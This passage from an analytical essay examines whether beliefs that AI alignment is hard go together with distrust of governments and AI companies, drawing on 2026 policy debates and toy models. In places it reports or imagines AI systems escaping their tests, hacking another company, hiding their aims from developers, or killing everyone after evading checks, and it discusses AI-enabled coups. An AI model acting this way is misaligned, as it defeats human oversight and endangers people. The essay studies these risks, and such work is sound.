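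On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is roughly how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about ten, and better models have lower perplexity.

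Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but thought perplexity a poor measure because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity could also make alignment harder, because it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that most worries Kaplan's colleague Evan Hubinger.

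The two rivals are discussing in public how to restrain themselves, which is unusual, and Kaplan objects more to the proposed metric than to the principle. But no company has accepted a limit yet, and neither man's proposal includes a penalty for breaking one.

Companies' private conduct is less encouraging. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. Anthropic can reasonably say that a modest bill has a better chance of passing. But legislators who hear a company warn of extinction and then read its mild draft may well conclude that it doesn't mean the warning.

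### How good is the response so far?

A single verdict on all this would hide large differences, so the scores below separate governments from companies.

| | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | High since mid-2026 | High |
| Speed | Fast for executive orders, slow for federal law | Fairly fast |
| Technical quality | Low to middling | Middling |
| Binding force | Real in the EU and three states, weak in Washington | Very weak |

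Attention is the easiest to score, but Trump's posts showed that paying attention to the warnings isn't the same as believing them. The scores for speed depend on the starting date. The White House went from talk of a "hoax" to a task force in about 20 days. Congress has taken three and a half years to reach draft bills, counting from the scientists' statement on extinction risk in May 2023.

The American response looks worst on technical quality. Officials who wanted to restrict two models used an export law because they had nothing better. In the version of his essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball doubted that an administration with so few technical experts could soon write a good safety standard. For someone worried about alignment, the June order also tests for the wrong thing. A model that hid its aims from its developers but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't count as a covered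 model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights is more favorable in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that a government benchmark for dangerous models is a sturdier foundation than anything in Biden's order. That seems right about cyberattacks, and officials could add tests for deception later.

The companies score slightly better on quality because they know their own models and test them for misalignment. OpenAI shelved a model in September after it did badly in alignment tests, though METR found Anthropic's evidence about its own risks far from adequate. The companies score low on binding force because they can drop most of their promises whenever they like.

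### How do optimists and pessimists read the record?

Shakeel Hashim is the most clearly optimistic about these events. On 4 December he called the new bills "an immensely positive sign", because vague remarks about doing something had turned into legal text within a few months. The main bipartisan proposal in the summer would have overridden state laws, but none of the three leading bills in December would. He describes 18 months as a very long wait, but he thinks Congress now has good options and might take one.

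Max Stier, who runs the Partnership for Public Service, which works to improve the federal government, told the Associated Press in September that political leaders' signals didn't reflect an understanding of the crisis, and that "delay is going to prove very costly." Senator Rick Scott was blunter, saying Congress hadn't managed election security or the budget and asking why it would do any better with AI. Events since then haven't refuted either man. A pessimist can point out that everything Hashim celebrates is still a proposal, and that the administration's strongest action was a temporary shutdown of models under a law written for other purposes.

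RANE, a risk consultancy, raised the opposite objection, warning that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. Someone who holds that view would see the government's June interventions as incompetent because they went too far.

The record so far supports some forecasts over others. Stefan Schubert and Matthew Barnett correctly expected people to notice the danger before a catastrophe. Barnett's prediction of federal rules against deception is still unresolved, but it looks more plausible now that a bill would put government evaluators inside the companies. In the 2023 study of forecasters, the sceptics gave a 10% chance that the US would require testing before deployment by 2030, and the concerned group gave 80%. No such requirement exists yet, but 10% already looks too low and 80% looks closer. Katja Grace's claim that governments can slow down a valuable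 technology also has some support, since one government did so for 18 days using a law meant for something else.

Nate Soares's view that warning shots wouldn't change much has held up less well. After a model broke out of its tests and hacked another company, bills, a task force and a Senate investigation followed within months. These responses don't refute his view, because he was asking for sound policy rather than activity. Campaign groups and departing staff also pressed hard for a response, so the record is little evidence of how institutions would have responded without that pressure.

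The pessimists' case about coordination capacity has not weakened. Johnson refused a moratorium on the grounds that America would "lose our edge to China", the fear that makes each side race. Altman and Kaplan's discussion concerns American companies, and none of the three bills could bind a Chinese company.

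## Who holds one belief without the other?

The best-known mixed position belongs to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They are about as pessimistic about alignment as anyone, yet they now spend most of their effort trying to persuade governments to halt AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks careful developers can build AI safely, but that nobody can stop others from building it. Some writers expect institutions to fail even if alignment succeeds, and a few participants in a 2021 forum discussion reported mixed views. These cases show that people can hold one belief without the other, but not how many do.

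### Did MIRI become more hopeful about governments?

MIRI has changed its mind before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed".

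For the next two years, MIRI's leaders had no plan they believed in. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post, supposedly as a joke, that the new strategy was "death with dignity". As Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, he began the post by saying that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". At that point MIRI clearly fit the usual pattern of pessimism about both alignment and institutions.

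It then turned to advocacy in 2023. That change alone doesn't show whether its leaders had become more hopeful about governments. Suppose they had once given research a 10% chance of preventing catastrophe and an international halt a 1% chance. If their estimate for research fell to 0.5% and their estimate for a halt stayed at 1%, they would switch to advocacy without becoming more hopeful about governments. They would also switch if their estimate for research fell to 2% and their estimate for a halt rose to 4%, but then they would have become more hopeful.

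Their own account fits the second story. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that it had become less hopeful about a technical solution arriving in time and more hopeful about policy. In March 2023, Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the fairly sensible reaction surprised MIRI's leaders. Later that year MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI said it would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of 2023.

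But the hope rose from a very low level. The same update said that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan looked even worse. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) described the institute as "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments. A month later MIRI called persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development "the most viable path", but it could believe this and still think the effort would probably fail.

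MIRI's hope is also for what governments might do after a great deal of persuasion, not for what they would do by default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper by its governance researchers, considers four ways the world might handle advanced AI. In one, governments regulate AI lightly, much as they do today. In another, a single country tries to control AI development everywhere. The researchers find an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every scenario except the one in which countries build the ability to halt AI development and then use it.

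Lisa Thiergart, who managed research at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the strategy update. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from "hoping for substantial regulatory success" within one to three years.

In the discussion below the update, one of its defenders wrote that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they didn't assume that nobody would solve alignment in time. This person wants governments to act because of their pessimism about alignment, but someone can want governments to act without expecting them to. When a group campaigns for a treaty, readers can easily assume that it thinks well of governments.

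The same caution applies to ControlAI, a campaign group led by Andrea Miotti. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Campaigners have good reason to sound confident that success is possible, whatever odds they would give in private. MIRI is more useful here because it has published its doubts.

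Evidence from 2026 on whether governments can be persuaded to act is mixed. MIRI has compiled statements suggesting that China has been willing to discuss AI governance since at least 2017, though this is much weaker than being willing to stop. In April, at a forum on the danger from AI, Senator Bernie Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85* that a political action committee backing supporters of AI regulation won all six races it spent money on in November, but they think it unclear how much AI affected the congressional results.

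### Why would a company race towards something it fears?

Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world while warning that such systems could be catastrophic. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to be both careful and commercially successful, so that rivals have to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

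The full argument for being at the frontier goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not any particular company takes part.
2. Governments can't or won't stop everyone, at least not in time.
3. Some developers are more careful than others.
4. A careful company in the lead can set an example that rivals copy, gain influence over policy, and spend its lead on safety work.
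5. Alignment is easy enough for that work to succeed.

The second and fifth steps make this a mixed position, pessimistic about institutions but more optimistic about alignment. If governments could reliably halt everyone, a careful company could ask them to do that. If alignment needed decades, a lead of a few months would be almost worthless.

Amodei has stated versions of both. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. In a second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

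But Amodei isn't pessimistic about every part of institutional competence. The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and he wants legislation. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the *option* of a temporary pause, and in September Amodei called for slower progress. So he rates coordination capacity low, at least for a full stop, but, rightly or wrongly, he rates the diligence of companies, including his own, as potentially high.

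People who share his worries have criticized the strategy for several reasons. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that employees of a reckless AI company should leave and warn the world. He wanted to keep open a plan in which the better companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a post on the blog of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that this amounts in practice to the same plan as an openly nationalistic race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up so that the bad guys won't get there first.

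A more practical objection is about time rather than trust. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead to use for safety work when it matters. If alignment needed another six months of work, that lead would cover less than a sixth of it. CA23 concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices, and that its strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. The race argument therefore gets much weaker as alignment gets harder, even if all its assumptions about governments are true.

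Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts neither half of Amodei's position. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so outright.

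### Can governments do too much?

Matthew Barnett forecast in 2023 that the United States would adopt rules against deceptive AI. In an April 2024 post, he wrote that alignment will "probably be somewhat easy", but he expected the default response to AI to be too strong. He found it hard to name a single technology that society clearly regulates too little, and he feared that campaigning for more rules on AI would make an excessive response worse.

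Barnett would say that governments will notice AI and act, but he would be much more doubtful that they will act wisely, so whether this counts as confidence in institutions depends on the question. He counted delay as a serious harm because he thought AI could soon cure diseases and extend lives.

His case for easy alignment was partly that GPT-4 already seemed more ethical than many people, even on strange moral questions it had almost certainly never seen. He also argued that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. People could therefore train a system slightly smarter than themselves, use that system to help train the next, and carry on upwards. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of takeover risk depend so heavily on political will, disputed both halves of Barnett's outlook in the replies to *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. He recalled an experiment in which chains of weaker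 models supervising stronger ones helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers. He also named synthetic biology and gain-of-function research as technologies that governments regulated too little. (The United States has since restricted the second.)

Barnett agrees with many pessimists that governments judge technology badly, but he expects the opposite mistakes. A survey that measured only whether people trust governments to handle AI would put him and Yudkowsky in the same category.

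### What if aligned AI still goes badly?

Another group worries that institutions will fail *after* developers have learned to make AI do what people intend. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without any AI system rebelling. Economies and states serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments need people less, and ordinary people lose much of their power to object.

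A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. If nearly all its revenue came from a few companies running AI systems, it would have more reason to please those companies. The companies could then use their money to influence laws and what people read, which would make it harder for citizens to win back what they had lost. All of this could happen even if each AI system faithfully did what its owner asked.

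Competition could erode human influence even if everyone wanted to preserve it. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps slower human officials may fear falling behind its rivals. An optimist could reasonably reply that people with honest AI advisers would foresee the loss of human influence and vote against it. That might be enough in a country that could decide without worrying about rivals. Otherwise, preserving human influence might require companies and countries to coordinate, and alignment does little to improve their ability to do so.

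A seizure of power could happen much faster. A would-be dictator today needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse to fire on a crowd or falsify an election. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could replace those people with systems loyal to a single leader. Alignment would make this easier if the wrong person gave the orders, because the dictator needs machines that obey, and a misaligned army of them would endanger the dictator along with everyone else.

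Even without a dictator, several groups with obedient superhuman AI might fight each other. The forum post *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* expects early developers to build systems that follow instructions, which its author thinks is much easier than building systems that promote the good of all humanity. Rival groups could then use their AI to invent entirely new weapons. Nobody knows how such a contest would go, and striking first "might look like the least-bad option."

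These arguments belong in the corner of the original table where alignment is easy and institutions are incompetent. Someone can accept them without believing that alignment is easy, as long as they think serious dangers would remain after it was solved. They could worry equally about misalignment and coups, and each worry would give them a separate reason to be pessimistic about institutions.

### Does the correlation change direction with the question?

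The mixed cases suggest that people who think alignment is harder may expect less from the default response but have more hope for a negotiated halt. The table compares four people or organizations on both questions.

| | Alignment | Default response | An international halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Very hard | Far too weak | Unlikely to succeed, but the best hope |
| Lifland | Needs many years | Too weak without a deal | Worth trying very hard for |
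| Amodei | Possible with care | Slow, but governments can improve it | Infeasible and undesirable |
| Barnett | Probably somewhat easy | Strong, probably excessive | Undesirable |

A made-up example shows how the correlation could be positive on one question and negative on the other. Suppose 100 people think alignment is hard and 100 think it is easy. In the first group, 80 expect the default response to fail and 70 doubt that countries could negotiate a halt. In the second group, 40 expect the default response to fail and 90 doubt that countries could negotiate a halt. The correlation between the two kinds of pessimism is then about +0.4 if "institutions" means the default response and −0.25 if it means a halt, even though most people in both groups doubt a halt.

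Four cases can't confirm this, especially since they were chosen for being unusual or well known. The forum writer who posted about MIRI fits the pattern, since they think alignment is achievable but see "almost zero chance" that humanity will give up the prize of advanced AI. The 2023 study of forecasters adds only weak support, because the group more worried about AI thought an international halt slightly more likely but also expected more disasters.

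A plausible reason for the pattern is that an agreement to hold back should be easier to keep when racing is more dangerous, as in the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to race. A pessimist about alignment could therefore expect a halt to last once countries had agreed to it, but doubt that governments will see the need for one unless somebody persuades them.

The table also mixes up what people expect with what they want. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and the two judgements may influence each other. A commenter on the forum post warned against assuming that a high estimate of doom means support for government action and a low one means opposition. Someone might think the danger is great but oppose government action because they expect it to make things worse, or think the danger is small but support action because governments could reduce it further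 by ending the race.

### Do people believe what their strategy needs?

Each camp's beliefs are suspiciously convenient. MIRI needs governments to be persuadable, since it has given up on solving alignment in time. Anthropic would find it hard to justify building AI unless alignment were feasible and a halt infeasible.

Anthropic also has a great deal of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. It had also been telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, so losing confidence in alignment would be extremely expensive. His call for slower progress is some evidence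 that he will say things that are awkward for his business, though a company in the lead may lose less than its rivals when everyone slows down.

MIRI has smaller incentives of the same kind. MIRI (2025) held a fundraiser seeking $6 million to support its work raising the alarm about AI. One commenter on its strategy update worried that if MIRI staked its reputation on alignment being hard, apparent progress would damage its credibility too much for it to switch to another message. That risk would give MIRI a reason to dismiss evidence of progress.

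MIRI's history counts against the suspicion that its leaders believe whatever their strategy requires. They declared their own research a failure in 2020, more than two years before they had a better plan, and in 2022 they said publicly that they expected to lose. If strategy had determined their beliefs, they would have kept believing in the research or become hopeful about governments much sooner. Their hope rose after officials and the public reacted better than they had predicted, which is at least the order we would expect if they were responding to evidence. But they partly attribute the change to the success of their own campaigning, which they may overestimate.

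The same convenient pattern could arise without anyone fooling themselves if researchers choose employers who already share their beliefs. A researcher who thinks a halt is achievable is less likely to take a job at Anthropic, and one who thinks alignment is nearly solved is less likely to join MIRI.

The most informative people may be those who have planned for more than one outcome. Alexander defends letting the careful companies race but still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Lifland wants a deal with China, but if China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company stop improving its models' capabilities, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume capabilities work if nobody follows.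 He admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the pause was working. None of these plans requires its author to be sure whether governments will agree to a halt.

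## Does the difficulty of alignment decide what counts as competent?

The difficulty of alignment largely decides what counts as competent. A response is adequate if it is strong enough for the difficulty of the problem, so anyone who calls a response inadequate is comparing what institutions will do with what the problem requires.

Medicine works the same way. A doctor who prescribes aspirin and a day in bed has done well if the patient has a cold, and terribly if the patient has meningitis. Two colleagues who watched the appointment could disagree about whether she is competent purely because they disagree about which illness the patient has.

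### How can people agree about institutions and still give different verdicts?

Suppose Bea, Carl and Dina rate society's effort on AI safety on a scale that combines money, time and care. All three expect the effort to end up between 2 and 8, and consider every value in that range equally likely. They disagree only about how much effort success needs. Bea says 3, and since five-sixths of the range lies above 3, she gives an adequate response an 83% chance.

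| | Effort needed | Chance of an adequate response | Chance if a new law guarantees an effort of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 3 | 83% | 100% |
| Carl | 5 | 50% | 75% |
| Dina | 7 | 17% | 25% |

If we surveyed these three, we would find without exception that the harder one of them thinks alignment is, the less that person trusts society to respond adequately, even though all three agree completely about institutions.

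The last column shows how they would react to good news, in this case a law that leaves every effort between 4 and 8 equally likely. The law raises Carl's estimate by 25 points and Dina's by only 8, because Dina thinks an effort of 4 or 5 will fail just as surely as an effort of 2. Carl might find her reaction stubborn, even though they interpret the law the same way.

### Did Barnett and his critic disagree about governments?

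Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) predicted that society would give AI nearly the attention it deserves. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, he acknowledged that his disagreements with other people's policy proposals were often due to different views about how hard alignment is, not about how society would respond.

A critic replied that the same disagreement probably also explained most of their dispute about humanity's competence. The critic found that year's regulation slightly encouraging because it made governments a little more likely to eventually agree to halt AI development entirely. But engineers normally understand a dangerous machine fairly well before they switch it on, the critic argued, and nobody understood AI that well, so little short of a complete stop would be much comfort.

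The critic was roughly in Dina's position. Both people had seen the same summit and executive order, and both thought slightly better of governments afterwards. This explanation of the disagreement is only one person's guess, and people are often wrong about why they disagree. But Barnett had already conceded half of it, and the critic reacted to the news as we would expect if the guess were right.

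A newer debate is a better test because everyone in it was judging the same hypothetical response. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, check each other's compliance and delay superintelligence until 2040. This would be a great success by the standards of international diplomacy. But in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wrote that regulating the research while letting it continue hardly lowers the risk of extinction. This reader, who admitted to only skimming the scenario, put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the big companies carry on in anything like their current way.

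Another reader preferred a much longer halt, to give people time to become more intelligent, for example through genetic or medical enhancement. After an exchange with one of the scenario's authors, the reader guessed at the underlying disagreement: "I think alignment is way harder than you do". The reader thought we could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Neither reader objected that governments would behave worse than the scenario describes.

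### How far apart are the requirements?

People disagree enormously about what it would take to avoid an AI catastrophe. MIRI's *The Problem* says governments must intervene to halt development, and calls human extinction "the default outcome" if they don't. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks far less could be enough. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), he gives humanity a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. He wants people to do much more, but he doesn't think failure is nearly certain if they don't.

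People also disagree about how many companies need to be careful. Suppose there are ten leading AI companies, and each independently has a 90% chance of being careful. Someone who thinks only the company in the lead needs to be careful will put the chance of success at 90%. Someone who thinks a single careless company could destroy everyone needs all ten to be careful, and the chance of that is only about 35%. The second person will naturally sound more cynical about the industry, even though both have the same opinion of each company.

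Barnett expects regulators to do more as evidence accumulates that the problem is hard, which complicates the picture. Suppose he is partly right, and each extra point of difficulty raises both ends of the range of likely effort by half a point. If Dina is right that success needs 7, effort will be between 3 and 9, and the chance of an adequate response is 33% instead of 17%. If Bea is right, people will relax a little, effort will be between 1 and 7, and the chance is 67% instead of 83%. If governments raised effort by a full point for each extra point of difficulty, the chance would be 50% whoever was right.

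So a person's view of difficulty affects their verdict only if they expect institutions not to adapt fully. This is a much weaker assumption than that institutions are generally incompetent. A government could be quite good by historical standards and still not work ten times as hard on a problem that is ten times harder, particularly if it can't tell how hard the problem is.

### Would people manage an easy problem?

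If the difficulty of alignment fully explained pessimism about institutions, pessimists should become optimistic about institutions when asked to imagine that alignment is easy. Chris Olah's scale of alignment difficulty led to a dispute about this. Evan Hubinger expects developers to cope at the easy end of the scale, where alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine, though he added in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that they could still fail and that this would be particularly embarrassing.

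Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk and charitable giving, disagreed in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. He thinks people are not up to the challenge unless governments and AI developers start taking extinction more seriously. His example is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes because earlier steam engines were stationary and didn't need them. Cugnot allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle knowing that any serious mistake will kill them.

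He then gives two ways in which alignment could be easy and still end in disaster. In one, a company aligns its current model and scales up to superintelligence, but its methods fail on the new model. Small adjustments would fix the methods, but the model passes its tests, escapes its sealed environment and kills everyone before anyone can make those adjustments. The other is the familiar case of a company rushing to stay ahead of a competitor.

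Several readers objected that the story about the escape doesn't describe an easy problem. If methods that work on one model fail without warning on the next, and developers get only one attempt, alignment is hard. One reader took the steam-engine end of the scale to mean the worlds in which nobody has to get alignment right the first time. Another thought Olah was probably imagining that today's training and testing methods, or similar ones, would work all the way up to superintelligence.

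The readers seem right about that story, but their objection doesn't apply to the story about the rush, where the company has a working method and doesn't use it. Dickens gives a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction if alignment is easy *and* the methods carry over to superintelligence. He calls this "still ludicrously high", but it is much lower than his overall estimate. This suggests that most of his worry depends on how hard alignment is, though some of it would remain if alignment were easy.

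*How hard a problem is alignment?*, a later attempt to place alignment on the scale, begins by working out how hard a problem each label describes. This is sensible, because people who mean different things by "steam engine" can't agree on whether society would manage a problem of that difficulty.

### What does "alignment will be solved" assume?

A forecast about alignment can also contain a forecast about institutions. For example, the seemingly technical prediction that researchers will solve alignment in time depends on how many researchers there are, what their employers let them do and how long everyone else waits.

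In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, says that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, provided the world carries out the scenario's plan really well. But his overall view is that "we are not going to solve these problems in time." He and his co-authors give their plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. A survey would therefore count Kokotajlo as a mild optimist if it asked whether researchers *can* solve alignment, but as a pessimist if it asked whether they *will*.

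He also thinks the problem is hard. He finds the idea of solving it in three months absurd, and doubts that human researchers working alone would manage it in ten years. Like Hubinger, he worries that developers won't see a model's faults in time to fix them, and he expects making models safe to take extra time, just as seat belts add to the price of a car. He takes hope from the possibility that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might finish the job in a few years. Even if governments adopted the plan, he would put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

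Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 estimates of takeover risk, ordered by political will, are useful here because he describes what people are doing in each case. The table adds a figure from the middle of his range, which appears in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA.

| How hard people try | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work | 7% |
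| Plan D: roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place | 45% |
| Almost no dedicated effort | 75% |

Greenblatt has since become less hopeful about Plan A. He now puts the risk at about 19% for Plan A in *AI 2040*, and still at 45% for Plan D. According to the CeSIA essay, only a nearly ideal version of Plan A would get the risk as low as 7%.

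Suppose two people accept all three of the 2025 figures. Fay thinks Plan A and Plan D are equally likely, so she puts the risk at 26%. Gus thinks Plan D and almost no effort are equally likely, so he puts it at 60%. If someone asks how likely people are to keep AI under control, Fay says 74% and Gus says 40%. Gus looks far more pessimistic about the technology, even though he and Fay have the same view of it.

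Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, has become more optimistic about the technical problem and more pessimistic about AI companies. The CeSIA essay quotes him as saying that five years earlier he thought preventing misalignment would take some brilliant fundamental insight. Now he thinks a list of about 40 measures, "none of which seem that hard", would probably deal with much of the problem. But he has "updated drastically downward" on how many of them AI companies have the time or appetite for.

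In the earlier example, suppose his estimate of the effort needed fell from 7 to 3, and the range he expected fell from 2–8 to 0–4. The chance he gives to an adequate response would rise only from 17% to 25%. Someone who asked him every year whether things would be all right would hardly notice that he had substantially revised both opinions.

### Which questions would separate the two beliefs?

Even a carefully worded forecast can contain an unstated judgment. Oliver Habryka's doubt that governments would adopt tests "robust to deceptive alignment" is partly a technical prediction, because whether a test is robust depends on how well models can deceive. Barnett wasn't sure whether Habryka wanted tests that catch every deception, even minor ones, or tests that usually catch the most dangerous kinds, so his own forecast named methods that anyone could look for in the text of a law.

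A survey could do the same by asking about actions, needs and verdicts separately:

1. Out of 40 well-known safety measures, how many will the leading AI company be applying at the end of 2028?
2. Suppose that every leading company applies all 40 and that nobody builds a system smarter than people for another five years. What is the chance that people then lose control of AI?
3. Will the response of AI companies be adequate?

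The first question is about institutions, and people can answer it without a view on how many measures are enough. Existing ratings suggest that researchers could check the answers. The CeSIA essay reports that SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, gives Anthropic the highest score of any company, at 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already used across the industry would score 59%. The 24-point gap concerns diligence, because at least one company already follows each of those practices. The rating doesn't measure whether 59% would be enough.

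The second question fixes what institutions do, so differences in the answers should mostly reflect disagreement about the technology. It is better than asking how many years of work alignment needs, which is awkward for someone like Kokotajlo, who expects AI to do most of that work. The third question is the usual one, and researchers could test how well answers to the other two predict answers to it. If pessimism on the second question goes with pessimism on the third but not with low numbers on the first, the correlation comes from the standard people apply. If it also goes with low numbers on the first, people who think alignment is harder do expect companies to do less.

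Better still, researchers could run an experiment that asks half the respondents to assume alignment needs six more months of work, and the other half to assume it needs ten more years. Everyone would then forecast how long companies will delay their releases and rate how competent those companies are. If only the ratings differ between the halves, the assumed difficulty is changing the standard for competence. If the forecasts differ too, respondents, like Barnett, believe that companies would react to the difficulty.

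In the dispute over the steam engine, Dickens set out to imagine easy alignment, but his readers thought he had described a hard version of it. Survey respondents might also picture hard alignment when asked to imagine easy alignment, so the survey would have to say what "easy" means, for instance that methods that work on one model also work on the next.

### How much of the correlation can this explain?

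Judging institutions by whether they will do enough to solve alignment could by itself produce a strong correlation between the two kinds of pessimism. Suppose people's estimates of the effort alignment needs are unrelated to their estimates of the effort institutions will make, and that both vary equally widely. If people judge adequacy by subtracting the effort needed from the effort they expect, the correlation between thinking alignment is hard and thinking the response inadequate is 0.71. If estimates of institutions' effort vary twice as widely as estimates of the effort needed, the correlation is still 0.45.

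The effect is even larger when both survey questions are of the mixed kind. "Will researchers solve alignment in time?" and "Will society's response be adequate?" both ask, more or less, whether the effort will exceed the need, so anyone who answers consistently will give nearly the same answer to both. The 2021 survey of safety researchers had similar wording, which could explain its high correlation. The forecasts about government testing in the 2023 study also fit this explanation.

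But this explanation covers only verdicts on competence, and many of the disagreements are about what people will actually do. Blake, the sceptic in the 2023 study who trusted people's instinct for collective self-preservation, was making a claim about human behaviour. So was Nate Soares when he predicted that a warning shot wouldn't lead to good policy. Yudkowsky's account of the infants who couldn't get fish oil would be just as damning of institutions if alignment turned out to be trivial. And Shlegeris now expects companies to do less even though he thinks there is less for them to do, so a rising standard can't explain the change.

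The explanation probably accounts for much of the correlation in public argument, where people mostly make general judgments such as "governments are asleep" or "society is taking this seriously". It should account for much less among people who make specific forecasts. Nobody has yet asked the questions needed to measure how much it explains in either group.

Where the explanation does apply, it makes holding both beliefs reasonable. Dina's beliefs about alignment, rather than gloom, lead her correctly to expect an inadequate response. If she is wrong, her mistake is about the technical difficulty of alignment.

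She might even be right to call the institutions incompetent, depending on what they could have known. A doctor who gives aspirin for meningitis is incompetent if the symptoms were plain, but otherwise just unlucky. With AI, it is still unclear how hard alignment is. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. A competent institution that can't yet tell how hard the problem is would prepare for it to be very hard, just as a good doctor who can't rule out meningitis sends the patient to hospital.

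Dina would be making a mistake if she treated her verdict as new evidence. Suppose she reasons that institutions that respond inadequately must be bad, and that bad institutions will probably make even less effort than she first thought. She lowers her forecast from 2–8 to 1–7, and the probability she gives to an adequate response drops from 17% to zero. She has counted the difficulty of alignment twice, since she lowered her forecast without learning anything new about governments or companies.

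## Can shared causes and shared evidence justify the correlation?

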